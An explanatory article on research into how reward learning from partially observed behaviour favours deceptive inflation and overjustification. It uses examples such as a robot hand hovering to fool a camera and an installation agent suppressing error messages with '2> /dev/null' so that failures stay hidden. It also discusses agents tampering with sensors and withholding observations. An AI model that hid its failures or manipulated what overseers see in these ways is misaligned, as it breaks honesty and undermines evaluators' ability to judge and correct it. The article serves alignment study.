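# Deceptive inflation and overjustification: what reward learning favours when human evaluators see only part of an agent's behaviour

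## Learning a reward from people who see only part of what happened

Deceptive inflation and overjustification are two faults that can appear in an AI system when the people whose judgements train it see only part of what it does. Roughly, a system shows deceptive inflation when it scores well by looking better than it is, and overjustification when it gives up something of real value so that people will not underrate it. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) defines both terms and proves that, under certain assumptions, any policy that such training wrongly favours shows at least one of them.

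The best-known example, from 2017, predates the terms. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball. People watched clips filmed from a single camera angle and picked the one that looked more like grasping. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp from that angle. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), an OpenAI post by Dario Amodei, Paul Christiano and Alex Ray, describes this behaviour and how the researchers fixed it by adding thick white lines to the scene so that the evaluators could judge depth.

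The evaluators could not tell a hovering hand from a real grasp. They approved of what they saw, and hovering was presumably easier to learn, so the hand learned to hover without anyone programming it to fool them. Explaining exactly what went wrong requires the standard model of this kind of training. It is easiest to start with the version in which the evaluators see everything.

### Policies, trajectories and return

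Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and reward, and its problems are usually modelled as Markov decision processes. A Markov decision process consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, and fixed probabilities for the next state given the current state and the agent's action. "Markov" means that these probabilities don't depend on how the agent reached the current state. A reward function R gives each state a number. For the robot, a state would include the position of every joint and of the ball, and R might be 1 when the robot is gripping the ball and 0 otherwise.

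A policy is the agent's rule for acting: for each state, a probability for every action. One run of a policy from start to finish produces a trajectory, the sequence of states s₀, s₁, …, s_T. The return G of a trajectory is its total reward:

G = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + … + γᵀR(s_T)

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Lang and colleagues set it to 1 in most of their examples, so the return is a plain sum of the rewards.

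The starting state, the transitions and the policy's actions can all be random, so one policy can produce many trajectories with different probabilities. The true objective J is the average return over these trajectories, weighted by probability. For example, a policy that gets a return of 10 in 70% of runs and 0 in the rest has a J of 7. An optimal policy is one with the highest possible J.

The reward function R stands for whatever the evaluator cares about. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, no programmer writes R, so the training process has to infer it from the evaluator's choices.

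### From comparisons to a reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) learns a reward from people's judgements of an agent's behaviour. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, built a version with three processes that run at the same time. The agent acts in its environment, and a standard learning algorithm adjusts its policy to collect as much predicted reward as possible. A person compares pairs of clips of the agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marks which clip is better. The researchers fit a neural network, the reward model, to the person's answers and use it to predict the reward. As the agent's behaviour changes, the person compares new clips and the researchers update the reward model.

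The method needs little human feedback. OpenAI reported that a simulated robot learned to do backflips from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour, while the policy went through about 70 hours of simulated experience. The evaluator therefore never saw most of what the robot did. That gap is fairly harmless in principle, because more comparisons would shrink it. But more comparisons would not have solved the problem with the hovering hand, because another thousand clips from the same angle would have left the depth of the scene just as hard to see.

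Christiano and colleagues had already run into a quantity that video clips could not show. The standard robot tasks in their experiments subtract reward for large torques, the twisting forces at the joints. Because torques are not visible in a video, the researchers removed the penalty. That was reasonable for a benchmark, but a factory operator who has to replace worn-out joints would still care about torque.

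Fitting the reward model also takes an assumption about how returns turn into choices. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which this literature also calls Boltzmann rationality. An evaluator who compares trajectories a and b prefers a with probability

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (G(a) − G(b))))

The right-hand side is the sigmoid function of β times the difference in return. The positive number β sets how closely the evaluator's choices follow that difference. If the returns are equal, the evaluator is equally likely to choose either trajectory. If β is 1 and the return of a is higher by 2, the evaluator chooses a with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻²), or about 0.88. The Elo system in chess similarly uses the gap in points between two players to calculate the chance that one beats the other.

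In practice, Christiano and colleagues added a correction by assuming that the person answers at random 10% of the time, since people make mistakes even when the difference is obvious. The theory that follows omits this correction, and its evaluators compare whole trajectories instead of short clips.

### What full sight would settle

Suppose the evaluator sees both trajectories completely, follows the Boltzmann rule, and answers each comparison as many times as anyone likes. The frequencies of the answers then settle on the choice probabilities, and the formula also works backwards:

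G(a) − G(b) = (1/β) × ln(P / (1 − P))

A preference of 88% gives back a difference of about 2. Pick any trajectory as a baseline, compare every other trajectory with it, and all the returns follow except the baseline's own. What remains unknown is therefore a single constant, added to every return alike. It raises or lowers the J of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy is still the best. (If β is also unknown, the returns come out in unknown units, which does not change the best policy either.)

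Comparisons determine the individual rewards less precisely than the returns. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out exactly how much the rewards can vary without changing the comparisons. Rewards for transitions that the agent can never reach can take any value. Rewards can also differ by potential shaping, which adds reward when the agent enters a state and takes it back when the agent leaves. Over a whole trajectory these changes cancel, apart from an amount that could depend on the starting state, but the comparisons force it to be the same for all starting states. Two reward functions can therefore disagree at every step and still give the same returns up to a constant, which doesn't change how behaviours rank.

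The result depends on the evaluator making mistakes. Suppose three outcomes have returns of 0, 6 and 10 for one evaluator and 0, 4 and 10 for another. Both rank the outcomes in the same order, so if neither made mistakes, no comparison between outcomes could tell them apart. But they want different policies. The first is better off with the middle outcome for certain than with a coin flip between the worst and the best, which averages 5, while the second is better off with the coin flip. Under Boltzmann noise, an evaluator makes more mistakes when two returns are closer together, so how often each makes mistakes on the same comparisons distinguishes them.

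Skalse and colleagues stress that this result depends heavily on the precise form of the noise and on unlimited data, and they doubt that real people fit such a model perfectly. It therefore describes a best case. Lang and colleagues keep nearly all of its favourable assumptions and drop only the assumption that the evaluator sees everything, so any failure in their model comes from what the evaluator cannot see.

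### Judging a trajectory from its traces

They add two things to the standard model. The first is an observation function, which maps each state to what the evaluator sees. Different states may look the same. Applied along a trajectory, the function gives the evaluator's observation of the whole run, such as a video or a log file. In the robot example, it maps a three-dimensional scene to a flat picture, in which the hovering hand and the grasping hand look the same.

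The other addition is the evaluator's belief about what happened, since an evaluator who knows they saw only part of it has to guess the rest. For each observation, the belief B assigns a probability to every trajectory that might have produced it. These probabilities form a matrix with one row per observation and one column per trajectory, and each row sums to 1. A rational evaluator would base them partly on which policies they expect the agent to follow, but the definition doesn't require the beliefs to be accurate.

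The evaluator still cares about what really happened. Faced with an observation, they take the average return of the trajectories that could lie behind it, weighted by their belief. This average is the observation return, G_obs, and it takes the place of G in the choice rule:

P(a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × (G_obs(a) − G_obs(b))))

Suppose that in the robot hand example a real grasp has a return of 4, any failure has a return of 0, and β is 1. The evaluator compares two clips. In the first, the evaluator sees a hand over a ball and thinks a real grasp is three times as likely as a hover, so the observation return is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0 = 3. In the second, the hand plainly misses, so the observation return is 0. If the hand in the first clip was in fact hovering, both clips show failures, and an evaluator who saw everything would prefer each with probability 50%. This evaluator prefers the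 hover with probability 1 / (1 + e⁻³), about 95%.

The evaluator's reasoning is reasonable. If three out of four such clips did show real grasps, 3 would be the right average. But training changes the policy, which changes the share of those clips in which the hand is holding anything.

Evaluators can also go wrong because they lack time or expertise. Lang and colleagues set those causes aside and assume that the evaluator can competently judge whatever they see. This makes the model easier to analyse than most real reviewing. In practice, these causes overlap with limited visibility, since an evaluator who has no time to open a log sees as little of it as if it did not exist.

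### Agents that do more than anyone reads

Someone rating a chatbot's answer can read all of it, but an agent that runs commands, edits files and operates other software does most of its work unobserved. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, between October 2025 and April 2026. Each user instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes more than a hundred. The agent wrote about 2,400 words of output per turn, and users made only about 20% of the decisions on how to carry out the work.

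Those figures describe use, whereas the theory concerns training, but some companies train directly on users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain how Cursor, which makes coding software, turns users' responses to its Composer model into rewards and ships a new version as often as every five hours. They expect agents to work for longer in the background and return to the user every few hours or less often. They argue that feedback will then be rarer but clearer, because the user will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. This is true to the extent that the outcome shows what the user cares about, but it may not show an error that the agent silenced along the way.

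Sometimes the evaluator's view is limited by design. In *Adaptation of Computer Use Agents to New Software with User Manuals* (2026), the evaluator is an AI model that receives a description of the task and the last five screenshots of the agent's run. Its yes-or-no verdict on success is the reward that trains the agent. If the agent changes the wrong setting early in a long run and the last five screenshots don't show it, the reward is the same as if the setting were right. The evaluators in the theory make comparisons rather than yes-or-no judgments, but they too see only part of the agent's behaviour.

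### Where the theory came from

The worry behind the robot hand, an anecdote in a blog post, became a research problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). This report for the Alignment Research Center describes a hypothetical AI that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI's plans are too complicated for people to follow, so people judge each plan by the video that a prediction model expects the vault's camera to record. A plan that leaves a fake diamond on the pedestal, or tampers with the camera, can produce the same reassuring video as a plan that keeps the diamond safe.

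More cameras might help, and Christiano and colleagues thought it sensible to install them. But they did not want to depend on them, because a capable enough system might get around any set of sensors, and they disliked having to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the AI meant to guard it. They looked instead for ways to make the prediction model report the information it has.

Lang and colleagues asked what ordinary RLHF rewards when evaluators judge from observations alone, leaving aside what the AI knows. Their paper first appeared in February 2024 and was published at NeurIPS 2024. The hovering hand and the missing diamond are both cases of something looking better than it is. Lang and colleagues also found a less familiar possibility in the mathematics, an agent that does worse work because it spends effort making its good work visible.

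## What the reward model learns from partial sight

An evaluator who sees only a video or a log compares observation returns, but the standard training method assumes they compare true returns. Naive reward learning fits a reward model to these comparisons as if the evaluator had seen everything. With unlimited comparisons, we can work out exactly what the model learns.

### Working backwards from the choices

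The learner inverts the Boltzmann rule just as it would with full sight, and takes (1/β) × ln(P / (1 − P)) as the difference in return between trajectories a and b. The evaluator, however, produced the preference P by comparing G_obs(a) with G_obs(b), so the logarithm and the exponential cancel and leave

learned return of a − learned return of b = G_obs(a) − G_obs(b)

The learned return therefore equals the observation return plus a constant. Lang and colleagues state the consequence for policies in Proposition 4.1. The proof fails if the same trajectory can produce different observations.

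In the robot hand example, the evaluator preferred the hovering hand to a plain miss about 95% of the time. With β at 1, the reward model learns from this to score the hover 3 higher than the miss, although both are failures. A real grasp produces the same clip, so it gets the same 3 instead of the 4 it is worth.

Researchers usually check a reward model by testing how well it predicts comparisons it was not trained on. That test would show no error here, because the observation return predicts this evaluator's choices perfectly.

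### How good a policy looks

Reinforcement learning then looks for the policy with the highest average learned return. The constant makes no difference to the ranking, so this amounts to maximising the observation objective J_obs, the average observation return over the trajectories a policy produces. Lang and colleagues reorder the sum to show how J_obs differs from the true objective J:

J = sum over all trajectories of (probability that it happens) × G

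J_obs = sum over all trajectories of (average probability the evaluator gives it) × G

Both formulas use the true returns, but J weights them by what the policy does and J_obs by what the evaluator believes it did.

The two agree if the evaluator knows which policy is running, understands the environment, and updates their beliefs perfectly. Such an evaluator could misjudge some runs but would be right on average. They would not need to observe anything, since they could calculate the policy's average return directly. Lang and colleagues set this case aside as unrealistic. In J_obs, the belief attached to each observation stays the same whichever policy is running.

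### Two errors from one silent log

In the main examples of the paper, an agent installs software and the evaluator reads a log. One task is to install a graphics driver and then, if it seems worth trying, CUDA, which is Nvidia's software for running general computations on its graphics cards. Suppose that the log confirms the driver and contains nothing about CUDA. The agent may have stopped after the driver, for a return of 1. Or it may have tried to install CUDA, failed, and suppressed the error message. That has a return of −5: the driver adds 1, the failure subtracts 5, and hiding it subtracts another 1. An evaluator who finds the two equally likely arrives at

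G_obs = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2

If the agent stopped after the driver, its work looks 3 worse than it is. If it hid a failure, its work looks 3 better. Lang and colleagues define an error for each direction:

overestimation error = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation error = max(0, G − G_obs)

For any single trajectory, at least one of these is zero. The table adds a third case, in which the CUDA installation fails and the error appears in the log.

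| What happened | G | G_obs | Overestimation error | Underestimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped after the driver | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| CUDA failed, error hidden | −5 | −2 | 3 | 0 |
| CUDA failed, error logged | −4 | −4 | 0 | 0 |

The evaluator in this example is wary enough to think a hidden failure is as likely as not. But both histories get the same value, −2, which is wrong for either one. This value also ranks the hidden failure above the logged one, although the hidden failure is worse.

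### The identity behind the two errors

For every trajectory, the overestimation error minus the underestimation error is G_obs − G. If the trajectory looks better than it is, the first error is the whole gap and the second is zero. If it looks worse, the first is zero and subtracting the second gives the gap with its minus sign. Averaging over the trajectories of a policy gives

average overestimation error − average underestimation error = J_obs − J

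If a policy always produces the silent log, and the log hides a failure in 80% of runs, its J is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × (−5) = −3.8. Its J_obs is −2, so it looks 1.8 better than it is. The average overestimation error is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and the average underestimation error is 0.2 × 3 = 0.6, which also differ by 1.8. If only half the runs hid a failure, J and J_obs would both be −2, so the policy would look exactly as good as it is on average, even though the evaluator would misjudge every run by 3 and each error would average 1.5.

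When answers are simply right or wrong, overestimation errors correspond to false positives and underestimation errors to false negatives, as Lang and colleagues point out. Suppose a model gives 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and each right answer is worth 1. The evaluator accepts 10 of the 40 wrong answers and rejects 6 of the 60 right ones. Averaged over all 100 answers, the overestimation error is 0.10 and the underestimation error is 0.06. The evaluator accepts 64 answers, so J_obs is 0.64 and J is 0.60. The gap of 0.04 is again the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. The false positive rate is 10 out of 40, or 25%, because it counts only the wrong answers.

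The identity can also be written as

J_obs = J + average overestimation error − average underestimation error

A policy can therefore raise J_obs by achieving more, increasing the overestimation error, or reducing the underestimation error. The learned reward counts a one-point gain the same whichever way the policy gets it.

### Four ways to change what the evaluator thinks

Each error can go up or down when one policy replaces another, which gives four kinds of behaviour. Raising either error misleads the evaluator, and lowering either one informs them. The last column of the table shows how J_obs changes if the true objective and the other error stay the same.

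| Change | Example | Effect on the evaluator | J_obs |
|---|---|---|---|
| More overestimation | Suppressing the error message from a failed installation | Misleads | Rises |
| Less overestimation | Leaving that message in the log | Informs | Falls |
| More underestimation | Leaving no trace of a successful installation | Misleads | Falls |
| Less underestimation | Logging the successful installation in detail | Informs | Rises |

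Training on J_obs thus encourages one misleading behaviour and one informative behaviour, and discourages the other two. An agent that starts leaving its error messages in the log gets a lower score, even though most users would want it to do this. Making good work visible, which Lang and colleagues call justifying, raises the score. This is usually welcome and becomes a problem only when the agent gives up real value to do it.

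### When the rewards have to add up

In the derivation, the learned return could be any function of the whole trajectory. Many reward models can only score each state separately and add up the scores. The true return is such a sum by definition, but the observation return may not be, because how an evaluator interprets one step can depend on the rest of the log.

A second task from the paper shows how this happens. The agent can install the programming language Python, which is worth 1, and then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. NumPy adds 5 if the installation succeeds and subtracts 1 if it fails, as it always does without Python. By default, a success leaves nothing in the log and a failure leaves an error. If the log shows that Python was installed but shows nothing about NumPy, and the evaluator thinks there is a 50% chance that NumPy is installed, the observation return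 is 1 + 0.5 × 5 = 3.5. An empty log has a return of 0, so installing Python appears to add 3.5. If the log shows a failed NumPy installation, the observation return is −1 without Python and 0 with it, so Python adds only 1, and a model with one score per state cannot fit both differences.

Lang and colleagues acknowledge that such a model may be unable to represent G_obs, but they ignore the problem for convenience and expect the basic picture to hold. Their experiments offer a partial check. They trained reward models with one score per state on the choice probabilities of a simulated evaluator, then compared the resulting behaviour with what maximising J_obs predicts, over a range of beliefs and penalties. In the CUDA task, the two agreed throughout that range. The observation returns in that task happen to be ones that can be written as a sum of per-state scores, because the simulated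 evaluator is equally suspicious of a silent log with or without the driver.

In four settings of the Python task, the agent installed NumPy with detailed logging, although the theory predicted that it would stop after installing Python. The paper gives no reason for this, but the restriction to one score per state would push in that direction. Because the model must give Python a single compromise value, stopping there looks worse than it does under G_obs and a visible NumPy failure looks better, which both make trying NumPy more attractive. If that is the explanation, the restriction changes where the behaviour switches but doesn't remove the incentive.

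The restriction matters less for language models. *From r to Q* (2024), a paper on how preference training assigns credit to individual words, defines the state as all the text so far. The final state contains the entire response, so a reward based on that state alone can depend on everything in the response.

### Training without a separate reward model

Developers often skip the reward model and train a language model directly on comparisons. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the best-known method of this kind, DPO. The same problem remains, because DPO still learns a reward implicitly, even though it trains no separate reward model.

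The method starts from the usual goal in fine-tuning, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from the starting model. For any given reward, the best policy under that goal has a known formula: it takes the starting model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by an exponential of the reward, and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) goes through the next step, which is to solve the formula for the reward:

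reward of an answer = λ × ln(new probability / starting probability) + a constant for the prompt

Here λ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The constant cancels when the evaluator compares two answers to the same prompt. The choice rule then depends only on the two models' probabilities, and training adjusts the new model until the rule matches the evaluator's choices.

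Suppose two answers are equally good, but one looks better by 2 because its worst mistake is somewhere the evaluator can't see. Let β and λ both be 1, and let the starting model give the two answers equally often. The evaluator prefers the better-looking answer 88% of the time, and training matches that preference when the model gives this answer e², or about 7.4, times as often as the other. If the evaluator could see everything, the model would still give both equally often.

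In *Inverse Preference Learning*, Hejna and Sadigh (2023) start from the Q-function, which gives the total future reward an agent can expect after taking a particular action in a particular state. They prove that, for a fixed policy, each reward function corresponds to exactly one Q-function. An algorithm can therefore fit the Q-function to the comparisons and leave the reward implicit. Their main theorem is that the resulting policy is optimal for the best-fitting reward, provided that the underlying reinforcement learning algorithm converges and a regularisation term (a penalty on large rewards) makes that reward unique.

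They also show that DPO is the special case in which each episode consists of a single action, the whole answer, and the evaluator compares answers to the same prompt. When the comparisons come from partial observations, the observation return fits them best, as before. The problem with per-state scores does not arise, because with only one action there is nothing to add up. The penalty for moving away from the starting model still keeps the policy from fully maximising J_obs, as it does in ordinary RLHF.

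The equivalence assumes that the model can represent the policy that fits the comparisons. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) argues that it typically can't, because a model has far fewer adjustable parameters than there are possible combinations of prompt and answer. DPO then fits the nearest reward its policies can express, which depends on how often each pair of answers appears in the data. The resulting policy can reverse some of the evaluator's preferences or earn a lower average reward than the starting model. If the evaluator saw only part of the behaviour, DPO is approximating the observation return, so this error adds to the one caused by the evaluator's partial view.

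## Deceptive inflation

When an agent suppresses an error message, the evaluator overrates the run, and naive reward learning passes the mistake on to the policy. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation and define it by comparing a policy π with a reference policy π_ref. The policy π exhibits deceptive inflation relative to π_ref if

average overestimation error of π > average overestimation error of π_ref, and

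J_obs(π) ≥ J_obs(π_ref)

In other words, the evaluator overrates the runs of π by more on average, and π looks at least as good overall. The definition needs both conditions. A higher J_obs alone doesn't indicate deceptive inflation, because a policy can also raise J_obs by doing better work that the evaluator sees. Heavy overrating alone isn't enough either, because the runs can still look so bad that training would never select the policy.

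In *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Filan's interview for the AI safety podcast AXRP, Emmons compares deceptive inflation to a child sweeping dirt under the couch because they would rather play than clean the house. The paper, which Emmons co-wrote, describes two broader patterns. An agent may do something harmful where nobody can see it to get a visible reward later, such as stealing money and then depositing it. It may also create the blind spot itself, by turning a camera away or changing what a program writes to its log.

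### Installing CUDA with the errors switched off

The silent log in the CUDA task is a blind spot that the agent creates. The agent starts with nothing installed and has three steps. At each step it can install the graphics driver, try to install CUDA with normal logging, try to install CUDA with errors suppressed, or stop.

| State | Reward | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|
| Start, or stopped | 0 | Nothing |
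| Driver installed | 1 | Success message |
| CUDA installed, with either command | 10 | Success message |
| CUDA failed, normal logging | −5 | Error message |
| CUDA failed, errors suppressed | −5 − r | Nothing |

The agent suppresses errors by adding `2> /dev/null` to the installation command, which discards error messages but keeps other output. The log therefore still shows when an installation succeeds, but shows nothing when it fails. The number r ≥ 0 is the extra harm of a hidden failure, since users can't fix a problem they don't know about.

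CUDA always fails without the driver. With the driver, it installs with probability p. Trying is worthwhile if 10p − 5(1 − p) is positive, which means p above 1/3, and the rest of this example assumes that it is. (If p is lower, the best policy is to stop after the driver, and a suspicious evaluator can then cause overjustification instead.)

Suppose the agent has installed the driver and the CUDA installation fails. A visible failure looks like the −4 it is worth. A hidden one leaves the same log as stopping after the driver, and the evaluator suspects with probability p_H that such a log conceals a failure, so its observation return is

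G_obs = (1 − p_H) × 1 + p_H × (−4 − r) = 1 − p_H × (5 + r)

Hiding the failure looks better than showing it if this is greater than −4, which gives

p_H < 5 / (5 + r)

The success chance p does not affect which command scores better, because a successful installation produces the same log and the same return of 11 with either one. When r is 1, the threshold is 5/6, so honest logging scores better only if the evaluator is more than 83% sure that a silent log conceals a failure. The threshold falls to 50% when r is 5 and to 25% when r is 15, because an evaluator who minds hidden failures more marks down a silent log more heavily for the same amount of suspicion.

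The next table compares all six sensible policies when p is 0.5, r is 1 and p_H is 0.5. It uses Lang and colleagues' assumption that the evaluator is equally suspicious of a completely empty log.

| Policy | J | J_obs | Overestimation error | Underestimation error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop immediately | 0 | −3 | 0 | 3 |
| Try CUDA without the driver, log errors | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| Try CUDA without the driver, hide errors | −6 | −3 | 3 | 0 |
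| Install the driver, then stop | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Install the driver, try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Install the driver, try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

The honest installation is the best policy and looks exactly as good as it is. The version that hides errors is worse by 0.5, because half of its runs fail and hiding each failure subtracts another 1. But the failed runs appear to score −2 when they actually score −5, so the policy's overestimation error is 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 and it looks better than the honest installation by 1. It therefore meets both conditions for deceptive inflation. Trying CUDA without the driver and hiding the error has the highest overestimation error in the table, but it looks much worse than the honest installation, so it does not count as inflation relative to that policy.

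The estimate that half of silent logs conceal a failure is poor once training has produced the hiding policy. That policy always tries to install CUDA, so every silent log it leaves conceals a failure. An evaluator who realised this would value a silent log at −5, below the −4 for a visible failure, and hiding failures would no longer increase the agent's reward. In the model, however, the evaluator's belief about each log stays fixed while the policy changes.

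Filan raised the same difficulty in the interview. The evaluator's beliefs influence which policy training produces, and that policy determines whether the beliefs were right. Emmons said that the team had considered letting evaluators choose their beliefs for the behaviour those beliefs would produce. That would work well here, because training selects the honest installation if p_H is above 5/6. Its log always ends in an error or a success message, so the evaluator never sees the silent log they distrust, and their suspicion never leads them to misjudge the agent.

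### The example in simulated training

The results of Lang and colleagues' experiments with a simulated evaluator matched these predictions. They trained the reward model on the exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of the CUDA task's eight possible trajectories, then used a standard algorithm, value iteration, to find the best policy for the learned scores. With the settings in the table, all ten training runs ended in the hiding policy. When they varied p_H and r, the policy switched between hiding and logging where the formula predicts.

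The match confirms the algebra, but it is weaker evidence about real training, where the reward model learns from a limited number of noisy answers. Value iteration also considers every available action, whereas an agent that learns by trial and error has to try the hiding command before training can reward it.

An agent can also inflate the evaluator's estimate of its return by doing less. In the Python task, the log by default shows a NumPy installation only if it fails. Suppose that the installation succeeds half the time and that an evaluator who sees only the message about Python is 90% sure that NumPy is there too. An agent that stops after Python has a J of 1 but a J_obs of 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5. An agent that tries to install NumPy has a J of 3 but a J_obs of only 2.75, because half of its runs end in a visible error. Naive reward learning therefore favours stopping after Python, and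 the simulated training also led to this policy. The evaluator overestimates this agent's return by 4.5, even though the log is a complete and accurate record of what the agent did.

### Cases that test the definition

The definition puts no condition on J, so a policy can exhibit deceptive inflation and still be an improvement. If the reference policy installs the driver and stops, the hiding policy raises J from 1 to 3, which makes users better off. It also raises J_obs from −2 to 4.5 and the overestimation error from 0 to 1.5, so it counts as deceptive inflation. Of the 6.5 increase in J_obs, 2 comes from better work, 3 from removing an underestimation error and 1.5 from overestimation, which is the part the definition identifies.

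The paper's main theorem uses an optimal reference policy, which other policies can equal but not improve on. If r is 0, the hiding policy in the CUDA example has a J of 3.5, the same as the honest one. It still has a J_obs of 4.75 and an overestimation error of 1.25, so it counts as inflation even though it is no worse by the evaluator's own values.

The choice of reference policy worried the researchers. Emmons told Filan that the wrong one could change what the definition means, and that an optimal reference limits the comparison to policies that would get the task done. The written definition still accepts any reference policy. Filan pointed out that even an optimal one can give odd results. If the best policy teaches the evaluator a great deal, an agent that teaches them less could count as deceptive. Emmons agreed that a more modest reference might make sense in that case.

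In another of the team's test cases, an agent does nothing when it could have read the evaluator a phone book. The evaluator would have learned something from the reading, but nothing they care about. Overestimation error only measures mistakes about the return, so an agent that leaves people ignorant of such things isn't deceiving them.

Even the best policy can look better than it is. One of the paper's examples has four outcomes, a, b, c and d. The evaluator can't tell a from b, or c from d, and considers all four equally likely. Suppose they are worth 10, 8, 2 and 0, and that an agent that tries for a ends up with d half the time, while it can reach any of the others reliably. The best choice is b, which is worth 8, because trying for a yields only 5 on average. Naive reward learning also chooses b, because a and b both look like 9 and b gets that score every time. The evaluator overrates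 the agent's work by 1 but gets the best available policy. Choosing b is inflation relative to choosing c, which is worth 2 and looks like 1, but not relative to the optimal policy, which is also to choose b.

Lang and colleagues vary the rewards and risks and show that the policy training favours can be optimal or suboptimal, and in either case can look better or worse than it is. In one variant, the evaluator can't tell the best outcome from a disastrous one, so training favours a mediocre policy that looks slightly worse than it is. The size of the evaluator's error therefore doesn't show how much value the policy has lost.

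An agent may also hide bad luck that it did not cause. In another of the paper's examples, the agent sometimes starts in a bad state, and the evaluator can't directly see which state it started in. Suppose an agent maintains a database that is sometimes already corrupted when it arrives, which reduces the return by 10. The normal work is worth 2 either way, so the best possible return after a bad start is −8. But a corrupted database takes an extra step, so if the agent also does the normal work, the log shows two steps, which never happens after a normal start. If it skips the work, the return is −10, but the log shows one step, just as it would for a normal run worth 2. An evaluator who finds the two explanations equally likely values that log at 0.5 × (−10) + 0.5 × 2 = −4. This is higher than the −8 for doing the work, so training favours skipping it.

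This is deceptive inflation, even though the evaluator in the paper's version reasons perfectly from what they know about the environment and what they expect of the agent. The problem arises partly because the evaluator's score includes the damage the agent inherited. If evaluators could leave that out, doing the work would appear to score 2 and skipping it 1, and the agent would no longer have an incentive to hide the bad start. The best policy would stay the same, since the agent can't change how it starts.

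### Whether this is deception

The definition doesn't require the agent to want to mislead anyone, or even to have a concept of the evaluator. Lang and colleagues base it on Park and colleagues' (2023) informal definition of deception as "the systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. They represent the systematic inducement of false beliefs by comparing a policy's average error over its runs with the reference policy's. The other outcome is a good evaluation, which they represent by requiring J_obs to be at least as high as the reference policy's.

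Filan asked about evaluators who reason badly. If a robot opens the refrigerator door and its owner somehow concludes that it has cleaned the whole house, it seems unfair to call that deception. Emmons replied that the definition deliberately ignores what goes on inside the agent and is meant for behaviour learned by trial and error. If opening the refrigerator regularly earned approval, training would reinforce it, and the robot would open refrigerators because doing so misleads people. In Emmons's view, the definition fits ordinary usage better for a policy learned this way than for a single misunderstanding with no training behind it.

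Other researchers do require intent. Ward and colleagues (2023) define deception using causal models of games. Under their definition, as given in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023), an agent S deceives an agent T about a proposition if S intentionally causes T's decision, T has a false belief about the proposition, and S does not believe the proposition. In the paper's example, a weak player bluffs its opponent into not attacking.

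Ward and colleagues also avoid claims about inner mental states. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) explains that they replace belief with acceptance, which shows in behaviour. An agent believes a proposition in this sense if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would act differently if it observed that the proposition was false. Researchers can test this by changing what the agent observes and checking whether its behaviour changes.

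The CUDA example meets Lang and colleagues' definition but not Ward and colleagues'. An evaluator with a p_H of 0.5 values the silent log at −2, but would value it at 1 if they had observed that no installation failed. They are not acting as though they had observed this, so by the acceptance test they don't have the false belief that Ward and colleagues' definition requires. Lang and colleagues' definition covers any shift in the evaluator's estimate, including one that leaves them unsure.

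Intent is harder to establish. One test is whether the agent would still suppress errors if it knew that nobody would read the log. The policy in the example depends only on the state of the machine, so it would keep hiding them. That looks more like a habit learned in training than a plan to fool someone. A more capable agent might hide errors only when someone is going to check, and a definition that ignores intent would not distinguish the two. Both agents would mislead the evaluator equally, but a developer would have more reason to worry about the second, which could adapt to new checks.

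In their survey *AI Deception*, Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025) also define deception without reference to intent. Drawing on theories of animal signalling, they call a signal deceptive if the receiver responds to it rationally, the response benefits the sender, and the receiver's belief differs from the sender's. They contrast this with definitions that require a false statement. Those definitions would miss the CUDA case, because a silent log contains no false statement. Chen and colleagues also require the pattern to be reproducible, to separate deception from occasional errors that happen to please users. The hiding policy easily meets this requirement. But anyone who applies their definition has to work out what the AI believes, to compare it with the receiver's belief. Lang and colleagues instead compare the evaluator's estimate with the true return, which they can calculate in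 their examples without knowing what the agent believes.

Deceptive inflation also differs from deceptive alignment, a hypothetical case that Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. A deceptively aligned AI makes people believe it shares their goals while it plans to take over later. The CUDA agent does what training rewarded and has no such plan. Changing what the evaluator can see would change what training rewards, but a deceptively aligned system might behave well under better observation and still keep its own goals.

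The abstract of the first version of Lang and colleagues' paper called the failure "deception", and the published version calls it "deceptive inflation". The narrower name is more accurate, because their general definition of deception allows any measure of the evaluator's error and any objective, while inflation covers only errors that make the agent's work look better than it is. An AI that pretended to be less capable than it was, perhaps to avoid restrictions, would deceive people without inflating its performance.

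### When an assistant with the right goals withholds information

In all these examples, training gives the agent the wrong objective. Emmons told Filan that follow-up work would examine whether an agent with exactly the right objective might still deceive people or tamper with sensors. The follow-up uses assistance games, in which a person and an AI assistant share a reward function that only the person knows. In a partially observable assistance game, each may also see only part of the world.

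Emmons, Oesterheld, Conitzer and Russell (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, prove that the best assistant must sometimes withhold observations from the person it is helping. Withholding can help because people make mistakes, and information can change how often they make them. By contrast, extra information never hurts a single decision-maker who uses it perfectly.

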